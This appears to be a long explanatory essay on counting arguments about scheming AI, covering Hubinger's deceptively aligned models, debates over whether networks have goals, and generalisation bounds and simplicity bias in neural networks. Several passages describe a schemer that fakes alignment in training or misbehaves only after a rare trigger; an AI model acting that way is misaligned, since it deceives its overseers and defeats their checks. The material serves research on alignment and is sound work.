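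A network can represent a concept without having it as a goal. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents the instruction not to kill humans. A system can also represent a war because it believes one has begun or because it aims to start one. For a concept to become a goal, something in the network has to make it guide action in the right direction. Carlsmith thinks training might do this largely by reusing the parameters that already represent the concept.

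In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, used the idea of a pointer to compare three kinds of model that all perform perfectly in training. He pictured each model as a world model, an optimisation procedure and a *mesa-objective*, the goal the procedure pursues. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective written into it. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever the developers want. A deceptively aligned model is a schemer with some other long-term goal.

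Hubinger assumed that all three need the same world model and the same optimisation procedure, so only the length of the mesa-objective differs. A schemer's objective can be very short, since any long-term goal will do, even making paperclips. The developers' objective may be complicated, and even a pointer to it has to be right in every case. He compared this pointer to a duckling's way of finding its mother. The rule "the first thing I see" is short but fails if a human raises the duckling, and a rule that always works is longer.

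Robert Kirk objected in the comments that a schemer needs the pointer too. It can do what training rewards only if its world model contains what that is and the optimisation procedure can refer to it. An aligned model with the same world model could then use the same reference as its goal, and the reference should take about as much capacity in both models.

Hubinger's answer depends on the difference between a network's weights and its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs. A schemer can work out what the developers want each time it runs, so this information need not take up space in the weights, whereas an aligned model has to store its goal there. Kirk replied that an aligned model's weights could just as well contain the instruction to work out what the developers want and then do it. He later accepted Hubinger's position for the case where the world model is extremely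 simple, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, and the network has to derive everything else as it runs.

Large language models don't fit that case well, because their weights already encode many human concepts. Kirk's original objection seems stronger for them, and Carlsmith estimates that a schemer could save at most a few dozen bits. He also doubts that a schemer would differ from other models only in its goals, since it might need extra parameters for reasoning about when to deceive. The duckling's problem remains, though, because "what the developers want" and "what the developers will approve of" could take equally few bits to point at.

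### Whether there is a goal to count

In Hubinger's picture, the goal has a separate place, which Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", and changing its contents would make the rest of the system pursue something else. Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that real networks are unlikely to work like this. A system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, so training the whole network for its task is usually more efficient.

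*Goal realism* is their name for the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. They prefer *goal reductionism*, which holds that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people describe some patterns of behaviour as goals. On this view, the description may be useful, but there is no further fact about what the network really wants.

Belrose and Pope think this is true even of a system that contains an explicit objective. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a second network estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is small, the result depends mostly on which plans the language model tends to propose. If N is enormous, the planner finds plans that exploit errors in the estimates, such as telling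 the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. The planner doesn't cleverly pursue the goal of avoiding lawsuits in either case.

The example shows that an internal objective doesn't determine behaviour by itself, but knowing the objective can still help predict behaviour. An engineer who knew about the lawsuit estimates could predict that raising N would produce strange plans, which would be hard to guess from the planner's behaviour when N was small.

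*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) goes further than Belrose and Pope, concluding that purposeful agents exist only as constructs of an observer, who attributes a purpose to a system when doing so improves predictions enough to be worthwhile. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a related test by Orseau and colleagues, which calculates the probability that a system is better described as an agent than as a device. By this standard, a typical Boolean function of 100 features would hardly ever count as a goal, because stating it would take as many bits as listing all its outputs.

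The opposing view is that goals depend on how a system works inside. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) argues that simulated creatures can appear to act with intention without having goals of their own, since some of them aren't causal entities separate from their environment. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers AI agents built around language models, using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of belief and desire, which requires internal states of a particular kind. It concludes that the agents meet his conditions because they represent their beliefs and desires in English. An agent's goal written as 100 characters of text, at eight bits each, takes 800 bits, the same as the weighted sum. Chalmers contrasts two older projects for discovering what a person believes and wants. Donald Davidson's interpreter could use only the person's behaviour, while David Lewis's could use every physical fact about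 the person.

Researchers have looked for goals inside networks, with mixed results. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They concluded that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. But the weights determine everything a network does, and running a network on examples of both tasks would usually show which one it had learned. So the weights did contain the information in some form, and the classifier failed to extract it.

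Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square on a grid. They could decode from its activations a rough map of where the agent and the goal square were, as well as the next few moves it planned. Its actions were broadly consistent with that map. This is evidence for more than a set of unrelated habits, but Chalmers's distinction implies that representing where the goal square is isn't the same as wanting to reach it.

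The behaviour was harder to summarise. When the grid contained a locked door, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Collecting keys might be a second, weaker goal or only a habit. A reductionist can use whichever description predicts better, while a realist would expect something in the network to determine which is correct.

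A goal can also be described in more or less detail. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants cheese in general, this piece of cheese or relief from hunger, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it later. Each added detail splits one goal into several. In the example with 100 features, adding one feature squares the number of ways to sort the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares choosing a description to choosing a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

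A reductionist counts policies. Belrose and Pope argue that a goal can't change without a change in behaviour in some possible situation. If they are right, and those situations all appear in the network's input, the network can't have more goals than policies, and it can have at most 2^(bP) of either. Many of the policies wouldn't match any goal worth naming. A realist instead counts the possible contents of the goal slot. Belrose and Pope note that realism would make it easier to defend treating all goals as equally likely, since the philosopher Michael Huemer allows such reasoning only for whatever explains the rest. On this view, Shannon's count hardly limits the choice of goal, because a slot of 14 or 50 bits fits in any large network.

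Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese in one maze and for lemons in another, with no difference in its brain. In that case, even a complete description of a network's weights would not be enough to determine its goal.

Goals given in a prompt complicate the count further. Arghal and colleagues' agent headed for the goal square because it was instructed to, and with other instructions it could have pursued something else using the same weights. Chalmers distinguishes lasting attitudes, which a network would encode in its weights, from currently active ones, which it would encode in its activations. A network that pursues whatever goal its prompt describes has a single policy, but over time its activations could represent as many different goals as there are prompts it can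 understand and act on.

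## Whether limited expressive power explains why networks generalise

A network *generalises* if it also gives good answers to inputs it did not see in training. The dispute over learned goals is partly about generalisation, because people worry that a system will behave well on its training examples and badly elsewhere. For almost any task, most of the functions that fit the training examples are wrong nearly everywhere else, yet trained networks usually generalise. If they generalise because they are too small to express those wrong functions, the same limit might rule out most bad goals.

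### Four-digit addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope consider the task of adding two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to fill in a table with a sum for every pair. A training set of 992 problems fixes 992 rows. The other 99,999,008 rows can contain any of the possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 tables, a number with about 430 million digits, fit the training data perfectly.

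Belrose and Pope tried to calculate the share of these tables that would get more than half of the remaining problems right, but the answer was too small for their software. To find an upper limit, let N be the number of remaining problems. There are fewer than 2^N sets of N/2 problems, and a table filled in at random gets every problem in a given set right with probability 19,999^(−N/2). The share is therefore below 2^N × 19,999^(−N/2), or about 2^−614,000,000.

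This example comes from a real experiment in which the networks did generalise, even though 992 examples could not teach a network to add if all the fitting tables were equally likely. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on between 144 and 1,008 addition problems, with more than 1,000 training runs for each size of training set. Performance on new problems began to improve much faster at about 415 training problems. For the runs with 992 problems, they report cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network gives to the right answer, so the result doesn't translate directly into a percentage of correct sums.

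Perhaps the networks could not express the bad tables. Specifying one table takes 100,000,000 × log₂ 19,999, or about 1.43 billion bits (179 megabytes). A network with 10 million 32-bit parameters has only 320 million bits, so it can express only a tiny fraction of the fitting tables. At about 45 million parameters, the network has as many bits as a table requires, and Shannon's counting argument no longer rules out any tables.

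Caballero and colleagues' network was much smaller than either. It had a single transformer block that used vectors of 128 numbers and an inner layer of 512 neurons. Its main weight matrices therefore had 4 × 128^2 + 2 × 128 × 512 = 196,608 entries, and the remaining parameters bring the total to roughly 200,000.

| Parameters of 32 bits | Parameter budget in bits | Largest possible share of the fitting tables |
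|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6.4 million | 2^−(1.42 billion) |
| 10 million | 320 million | 2^−(1.11 billion) |
| 45 million | 1.44 billion | no limit from the count |

The network in the experiment could express almost none of the bad tables. But this doesn't explain why it learned to add, because its size still allows far more functions than the training data can rule out. The network has up to 2^6,400,000 settings, so specifying one takes up to 6,400,000 bits, while the 992 training answers contain only about 14,200 bits of information.

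A lookup table fits within the network's budget. Listing a training problem and its answer takes about 41 bits, so listing all 992 takes about 41,000 bits, or 0.6% of the budget. A function that gives the listed answers to these problems and answers 0 to all the others fits the training data perfectly but is wrong about almost everything else. Shannon's count doesn't prove that this architecture can express that function, but it gives no reason to think it can't.

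Excluding patternless tables leaves the rule for addition, but it also leaves wrong rules that are short enough to fit.

Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, when developers adjust the initial weights and the learning rate to suit the network's width. This is evidence against limited expressive power being the main reason networks generalise. If it were, larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more of the functions that generalise badly.

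### Networks trained to generalise badly

Belrose and Pope rejected the idea that networks can't express functions that fail to generalise because of an experiment by Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), Huang, Emam and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new inputs.

They did this by "poisoning" the training objective so that it rewarded correct answers on the ordinary training set and wrong answers on a second set of examples from the same source. They then tested the networks on a third set that they had not used in training.

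The simpler of two tasks was for a network to tell apart two classes of points arranged in a spiral, and the other was to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers.

| Task | Accuracy on training data | New inputs, normal training | New inputs, poisoned training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | perfect or nearly so | 98.5% | below 53% | 50% |
| House numbers | 100% | 97.1% | 28.2% | about 10% |

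Belrose and Pope describe the poisoned networks as no better than chance, but this is true only for the spiral. The poisoned house-number network scored 28.2%, which is still a severe failure for a network that made no mistakes on its training data. The two house-number networks had the same architecture and starting weights, so the set of functions that architecture can express includes both the good function and the bad one. For the spiral, Huang and colleagues also looked for bad solutions at regular points along the path that normal training took, and found one close by every time.

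Huang and colleagues had about 531,000 extra labelled images with which to teach the poisoned house-number network wrong answers. The extra images don't affect what the experiment shows about expressive power, but they leave open whether ordinary training could reach such a function. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) found that it can, from a bad starting point. This starting point came from training a network on the training images with random labels, which required no extra images and no knowledge of the correct answers. Ordinary training with the true labels then produced a network that fitted those labels but generalised badly. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) had already used misleading extra data to find solutions that did about as badly as random guessing, on a task where normal training gave more than 95% accuracy.

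We can also show that bad functions are expressible without searching for one. Huang and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that large networks can fit random labels on large sets of images. If an architecture can fit any labels on 60,000 images, it can fit the right labels on 50,000 of them and wrong labels on the other 10,000.

Two models with similar numbers of parameters can generalise very differently. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 on the same 50,000 small pictures. The linear model computed a weighted sum of pixel values and products of pairs of pixel values. Both models classified every training picture correctly, but the neural network classified 92% of new pictures correctly and the linear model only 49%. Since the models have nearly the same number of parameters, the difference must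 come from which functions each can express and which of those training tends to find.

Limited capacity therefore isn't the explanation. Training must favour some expressible functions over others, probably through a bias toward simple ones.

### What a finite class does guarantee

A limit on the number of functions can still guarantee generalisation if there are enough training examples. Suppose a function is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it nevertheless gets m independent random examples right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If a network can express |H| functions, the chance that any such bad function fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

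m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the finite-class bound, also known as the Occam bound. With that many examples, any function in the class that fits them all has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee doesn't depend on how training chose the function.

For the addition network, |H| is at most 2^6,400,000, so ln|H| is about 4.4 million. Guaranteeing an error of at most 50% would take about 8.9 million examples. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% would take about 444 million, although only 100 million different problems exist. Caballero and colleagues used 992. With that few examples, the bound guarantees 50% accuracy with 95% confidence only if the network has at most about 711 bits, or 22 parameters of 32 bits. A small enough set of expressible functions would therefore explain generalisation, but the actual network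 had about 9,000 times as many parameters as this limit allows.

The trillion-parameter network has up to 2^(1.6 × 10^13) settings. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% would take about 1.1 × 10^15 examples. Raising the confidence by reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion adds only about 1,600 examples.

Developers don't have that many examples. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. For a trillion parameters, that is 2 × 10^13 tokens, about one fifty-fifth of the examples the bound requires, even if each token counted as an independent example.

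### Shorter descriptions give better guarantees

The finite-class bound treats all expressible functions alike, but a variant gives stronger guarantees to functions with short descriptions. Before seeing the training data, someone chooses a code that assigns a string of bits to each function, so that no string is the beginning of another. If a function's string has L bits, it receives a share 2^−L of the permitted probability of failure. These shares add up to at most 1, so the earlier argument still works, and the number of examples needed for that function becomes

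m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of examples that is enough to guarantee a low error can be calculated from the length of the function's description instead of the number of parameters. If a trillion-parameter network learns a function that can be described in a million bits, about 70 million examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1%, compared with 10^15 when the calculation uses the number of parameters.

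This version of the bound allows the network to express any number of bad functions. It works if the function that training found has a short description, but it doesn't explain why training found such a function.

Language models don't predict every token correctly, even in training, so their bounds have a different form. For an error measure between 0 and 1, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

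√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The table shows what both bounds give for a large network with 20 examples per parameter, if the examples are independent.

| Description length per parameter | Maximum error if training error is zero | Maximum gap between training and true error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 55% | 53 percentage points |
| 4 bits | 14% | 26 percentage points |
| 1 bit | 3.5% | 13 percentage points |

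Researchers call a generalisation bound *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for such models by restricting how training could change the weights. Training adjusted far fewer numbers than there were weights, and a fixed procedure expanded these numbers into changes to all the weights. Anyone with the starting weights and the procedure needs only these numbers to reconstruct the model.

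*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) explains that these bounds use Solomonoff's universal prior, which Belrose had called irrelevant to neural networks. The bounds don't contradict her, because they use the prior only to divide up the permitted probability of failure and would hold even if gradient descent had no tendency to follow it.

Another approach is to simplify a finished model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the model with a version that uses at most P concepts from a pool of m. Counting the ways to choose these concepts gives an ln|H| of at most P × ln(em/P), where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 concepts from a pool of 100,000, this limit is about 5,600, or roughly 8,100 bits. The generalisation bound must also include the errors that the replacement introduces.

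### Compressing whole language models

Until 2026, the best bounds for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter came from describing the model by its weights, stored in four bits each. This description gets longer with every added parameter, even if the parameter holds no useful information. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights.

Their method uses a teacher model, which trains on real text, and a student model. At each step, the student generates many candidate texts, the teacher's predictions determine which one to accept, and the student trains on that text. Someone with the student's starting weights and the same random number generator can produce the same candidates, so a record of which ones were accepted is enough to reconstruct the trained student. When the two models' predictions are already similar, almost any candidate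 is acceptable, and recording the choice takes very few bits.

For models with up to billions of parameters, this gave descriptions of about one bit per parameter. The number of bits per parameter fell as the models grew, so the guarantee improved with size. When Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same level of performance, the functions learned by the larger ones took fewer bits in total to describe, even though the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold and larger networks can express more functions.

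The guarantee for language models uses the average cross-entropy per token, on which guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens scores 10.8. If C is the description length per training token, converted to natural logarithms, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the gap between training and true error is at most

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where Σ depends on how much the loss varies. With one bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 0.035. Leaving out Σ, the limit on the gap is about 0.64, compared with 2.0 for four bits per parameter.

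The description applies to the student, not the teacher, which was trained in the ordinary way. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the description's length without producing it, because finding suitable candidates could take impractically long.

The same method can detect memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training error kept falling, but its description grew enough to weaken the guarantee after about one pass through the data.

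Fine-tuning is easier to compress than training from scratch, because the description only has to cover the changes to an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a teacher without tight limits on its size. They then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting only a small set of numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values.

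The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, but well above the original model's accuracy in all four areas. Mathematics had 456,285 training questions, and the description of the student's changes lowered the guarantee by 7 or 8 points. By the formula, a reduction of that size corresponds to about one kilobyte of changes to a model that takes up gigabytes.

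### Transformers with simple targets

Bounds can also improve if the correct function is simple. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) compared two idealised ways to train a fixed-precision transformer. One method may choose any parameter setting that fits the examples, and it needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the network's parameter budget divided by ε, as in the finite-class bound.

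The other, called "Guess & Check", tries random settings until one fits. This method needs fewer examples if a much smaller transformer can compute the correct function. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 has on the order of 10 × 1,000^2, or 10 million, parameters. If a transformer with ten layers of width 10 can compute the correct function, the corresponding figure for random guessing is about 200,000, ignoring constant factors and the size of the alphabet.

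Henry and colleagues then trained real transformers by gradient descent on tasks such as checking whether a text contained every symbol of an alphabet. Functions that required larger transformers took more examples to learn, but the size of the network being trained made relatively little difference. This is further evidence that the number of functions a network can express is a poor guide to how well it generalises.

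The constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for actual models. Random guessing is also only a rough stand-in for gradient descent.

### When new inputs are not like the training data

All the guarantees so far assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, with the same probabilities. A common case where this assumption fails is when new inputs are longer than the training examples. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to three billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30 digits could sometimes handle 60, but beyond a certain point more training data made little difference.

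Yang and colleagues asked how long training examples must be to guarantee that a transformer that gets them all right is also right on inputs of every length. If the precision inside attention can grow with the input, no computer program can calculate a sufficient length from the transformer's size, even at depth two. Two transformers of modest size could agree on every text up to an enormous length and disagree on a longer one. If the precision is fixed, a length exponential in the transformer's size is enough, and in the worst case the training data must include a text that long.

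Henry and colleagues proved a guarantee of generalisation that depends on both the number and the length of the training examples. It applies when the texts are random and a fixed-precision transformer can compute the correct function. If the examples are shorter than a certain length C, which depends on the transformers' sizes, the theorem gives no guarantee for longer texts, however many examples there are. Once the examples reach that length, making them longer can greatly reduce the number required. With an alphabet of two symbols and C = 20, increasing the length from 20 to 40 reduces the number by a factor of at least 500,000.

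For other changes in the inputs, Zhu and colleagues point out that their bound fails unless labelled examples from the new source are available. With such examples, developers can test the model directly and don't need to compress it. If they use 10,000 independent test examples, the measured accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points above the true accuracy, with 95% confidence, whatever the network's size. But developers can only do this for situations they can anticipate and sample.

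Even when the inputs do come from the same source, a low average error can hide a consistent failure. Suppose a network adds correctly except when the first number is 4,821, when its answer is always one too high. It is right on 99.99% of four-digit problems, and there is about a 91% chance that 992 random training problems would all miss the fault. The network generalises very well by the standard of the finite-class bound, but it would be wrong every time for someone who only needed to add numbers to 4,821. A schemer that misbehaved only after a rare signal could have an equally low error on inputs like those in training.

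## Why the number of functions is not their probability

Networks trained on four-digit addition generalise, even though the great majority of functions that fit the training problems fail on the rest. We therefore can't tell from a count of functions which one training will find. People often turn a count into a probability using the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to expect one more than another. This works for the six faces of a die, but it can fail when there are several reasonable ways to list the possibilities.

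### Bertrand's chord

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on the method used to choose the chord at random.

| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than the side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
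| Join two random points on the circle | With one corner of the triangle at the first point, the second point falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius | The point is in the half nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint | The point is in a central circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

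In all three methods, the points in some set are equally likely, but Bertrand's question gives no reason to choose one set over another, so "random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

The phrase "random function" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, or from only those a network can express. It could also mean the function produced by random parameter settings or by a random program. Each meaning uses a different *measure*, a rule that assigns weight or probability to the members of a space.

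### One neuron, four measures

A threshold neuron with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each of its two weights can be −1, 0 or 1 and its threshold can be −1, 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 settings. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting to the function the neuron computes with that setting.

With a threshold of 2, the total reaches the threshold only if both weights and both inputs are 1, so one pair of weights computes AND and the other eight always output 0. With a threshold of 1, five pairs compute functions that depend on the inputs, such as OR when both weights are 1, and the other four always output 0. The lower thresholds mirror these two.

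| Threshold | Settings that always answer 0 | Settings that always answer 1 | Settings that compute something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| −1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The 12 settings in the last column each compute a different function, so the neuron can express 14 functions. But a random setting is 12 times as likely to give "always 0" as AND.

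In a tiny programming language whose programs are chosen by coin flips, a program that starts with 0 has one more bit and always outputs that bit. A program that starts with 1 has four more bits, which are a truth table. "Always 0" has a two-bit program and a five-bit program, so its probability is 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32. XOR has only a five-bit program, so its probability is 1/32.

| What is random | Chance of a constant function | Chance of XOR |
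|---|---|---|
| All 16 functions, equally likely | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| The 14 expressible functions, equally likely | 1/7 | 0 |
| The 36 parameter settings, equally likely | 2/3 | 0 |
| Programs in the tiny language | 9/16 | 1/32 |

Even when we count parameter settings, we still have to choose how likely each setting is. If each weight is 0 half the time, and 1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, the chance of a constant function rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The choice of the tiny language is just as arbitrary, and another language would give different numbers.

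For a real network, though, the developers have already settled much of the choice of probability distribution. They draw the starting parameters from a distribution written in their code and then run a known training procedure. Asking what training will produce is therefore like asking how long Bertrand's random chord is likely to be when the method of drawing it is known.

### Adding a hidden layer

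If two of these neurons feed their outputs into a third, the network has 36^3 = 46,656 settings and can express all 16 functions. The first two measures in the table therefore give the same answer, but counting settings still gives a very different one.

| Function | Settings for each | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 20,896 | 44.8% |
| The eight functions with one 1 or three 1s, such as AND and OR | 408 | 0.87% |
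| The four functions that copy or reverse one input | 392 | 0.84% |
| XOR, XNOR | 16 | 0.03% |

"Always 0" has so many settings mainly because of redundancy. In 15,552 of them, the last neuron outputs 0 for every input, so the two hidden neurons can take any of their 36 × 36 settings. To compute XOR, the last neuron has to combine two hidden functions, such as OR and NAND, so all three neurons need specific parameters. XOR also has the highest circuit complexity of any two-bit function apart from XNOR.

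Suppose someone trains this network on three rows of XOR's truth table: 00 gives 0, and 01 and 10 give 1. Two functions fit, XOR and OR, and they differ only on the input 11. Treating the two functions as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/2. Guess & Check, which tries random settings until one fits, would find OR 96% of the time (408 times out of 424). It would therefore usually generalise well if the correct function is OR, but badly if it is XOR.

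If a share p of the parameter settings computes the correct function, Guess & Check needs at most 1/p guesses on average. It therefore behaves much like a learner choosing among about 1/p functions, and the number of examples it needs grows with log(1/p), which is about 6.8 bits for OR and about 11.5 bits for XOR. A function computed by a larger share of the settings needs fewer examples, just as a function with a shorter description does in the Occam bound.

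### Random networks and simple functions

A larger network has too many parameter settings to check them all, but researchers can sample them. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) samples the settings of a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each. Seven bits give a truth table with 128 rows, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. The network has 2,001 parameters, so Shannon's count rules out none of these functions, and Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network could express almost all of them.

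They drew up to 10 billion random settings and recorded how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, though even one repetition would have been extremely improbable if all functions were equally likely. When the functions were ranked from most to least common, the function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, more than 10^36 times what it would be if all functions were equally likely. Probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude, but the rarer part of that range is an extrapolation, because a sample of 10 billion can't measure probabilities far below one in 10 billion. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

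The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity mainly by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low if a compression method can shorten the truth table by finding repeated pieces. Other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula, gave similar results. They explain the pattern with a general bound for maps from inputs to outputs. If the map itself is simple and many inputs lead to the same output, an output of complexity K has probability at most about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the map. The bound implies that any outputs the map strongly favours must be simple, but it doesn't prove that the map favours any.

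*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that a bias exists for a single neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above 0, if its random weights are as likely to be negative as positive. With n input bits, the number of truth-table rows for which the neuron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

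The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. Suppose n is 2 and the sizes are 1 for input a and 2 for input b:

| Weight for a | Weight for b | Inputs ab that give 1 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | none | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |

Every choice of signs gives a different number of 1s, and the choices are equally likely. The same is true for any n and almost any sizes.

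With seven inputs, "always 0" therefore has a probability of 1/128. The neuron can compute exactly seven functions with a single 1, and these share another 1/128. It can compute far more functions whose outputs are exactly half 1s (64 out of 128), but these also share only 1/128, so each has a tiny probability on average.

Adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for lopsided functions. Adding a hidden layer to the single neuron raised the two constant functions' share of the probability from 67% to 90%, and in very deep ReLU networks they take up nearly all of it. Not every network has this bias. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a neuron with no threshold gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so half its answers are always 1s. Some networks with other activation functions and large random weights seem to have almost no preference among functions.

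### Cancelling the growth in the number of functions

A network that gives each simple function a higher probability than each complex one may still produce a complex function, because there are far more of them. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 120. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of functions of complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), and the network is 1,024 times as likely to produce a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20.

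*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses this cancellation to explain why some networks generalise and others don't. The experiments used ten-layer networks with seven inputs and a smooth activation function called tanh. Increasing the spread of the random starting weights weakens such a network's preference for simple functions, so the experimenters could vary that preference without changing the architecture.

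With a spread of 1, the preference for simple functions nearly cancelled out the greater number of complex ones. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The network with a spread of 8 did much worse than the other when the correct function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random from all 2^64 functions that fitted the training data did no better than guessing.

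They also discarded every function above a certain complexity, much as a limit on circuit size would. Raising the limit made the unbiased learner steadily worse, since it had more wrong functions to choose from. The network with a spread of 1 was hardly affected by raising the limit beyond the complexity of the correct function. A small expressible set therefore helps a learner that treats functions equally, but a learner with a strong enough preference for simple functions does not need one.

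In tests on photographs and handwritten digits, as in the Boolean tests, networks with larger starting weights produced more complex functions and generalised worse. The networks in those tests were fairly small. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that training introduces.

Simplicity also has to be defined independently of which functions the network tends to produce. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has a simplicity bias by that measure. The Boolean experiments avoid this problem because they measure complexity by compressing truth tables, which doesn't involve any network. But a function that is simple by this measure could still be complicated for a person to describe, and vice versa.

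### Whether gradient descent finds what random sampling finds

All this concerns random parameters, whereas developers train networks with gradient descent. According to the *volume hypothesis*, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than those that don't, and gradient descent finds them mainly because of this larger volume.

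The closest agreement between training and random sampling comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and uses a few examples at a time. Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then recorded its answers on 100 other digits, which have 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible patterns of answers. They did this a million times from different random starting points and compared the results with a million random samples of networks that fitted the training data.

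Gradient descent and random sampling produced mostly the same patterns. The 913 patterns that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the probability under gradient descent and 99.96% under random sampling. In each case, a few tens of patterns made up 90% of the total. Average error on the 100 digits was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling, so gradient descent generalised no better here. Agreement was similar but sometimes weaker for clothing pictures, film reviews and radar data.

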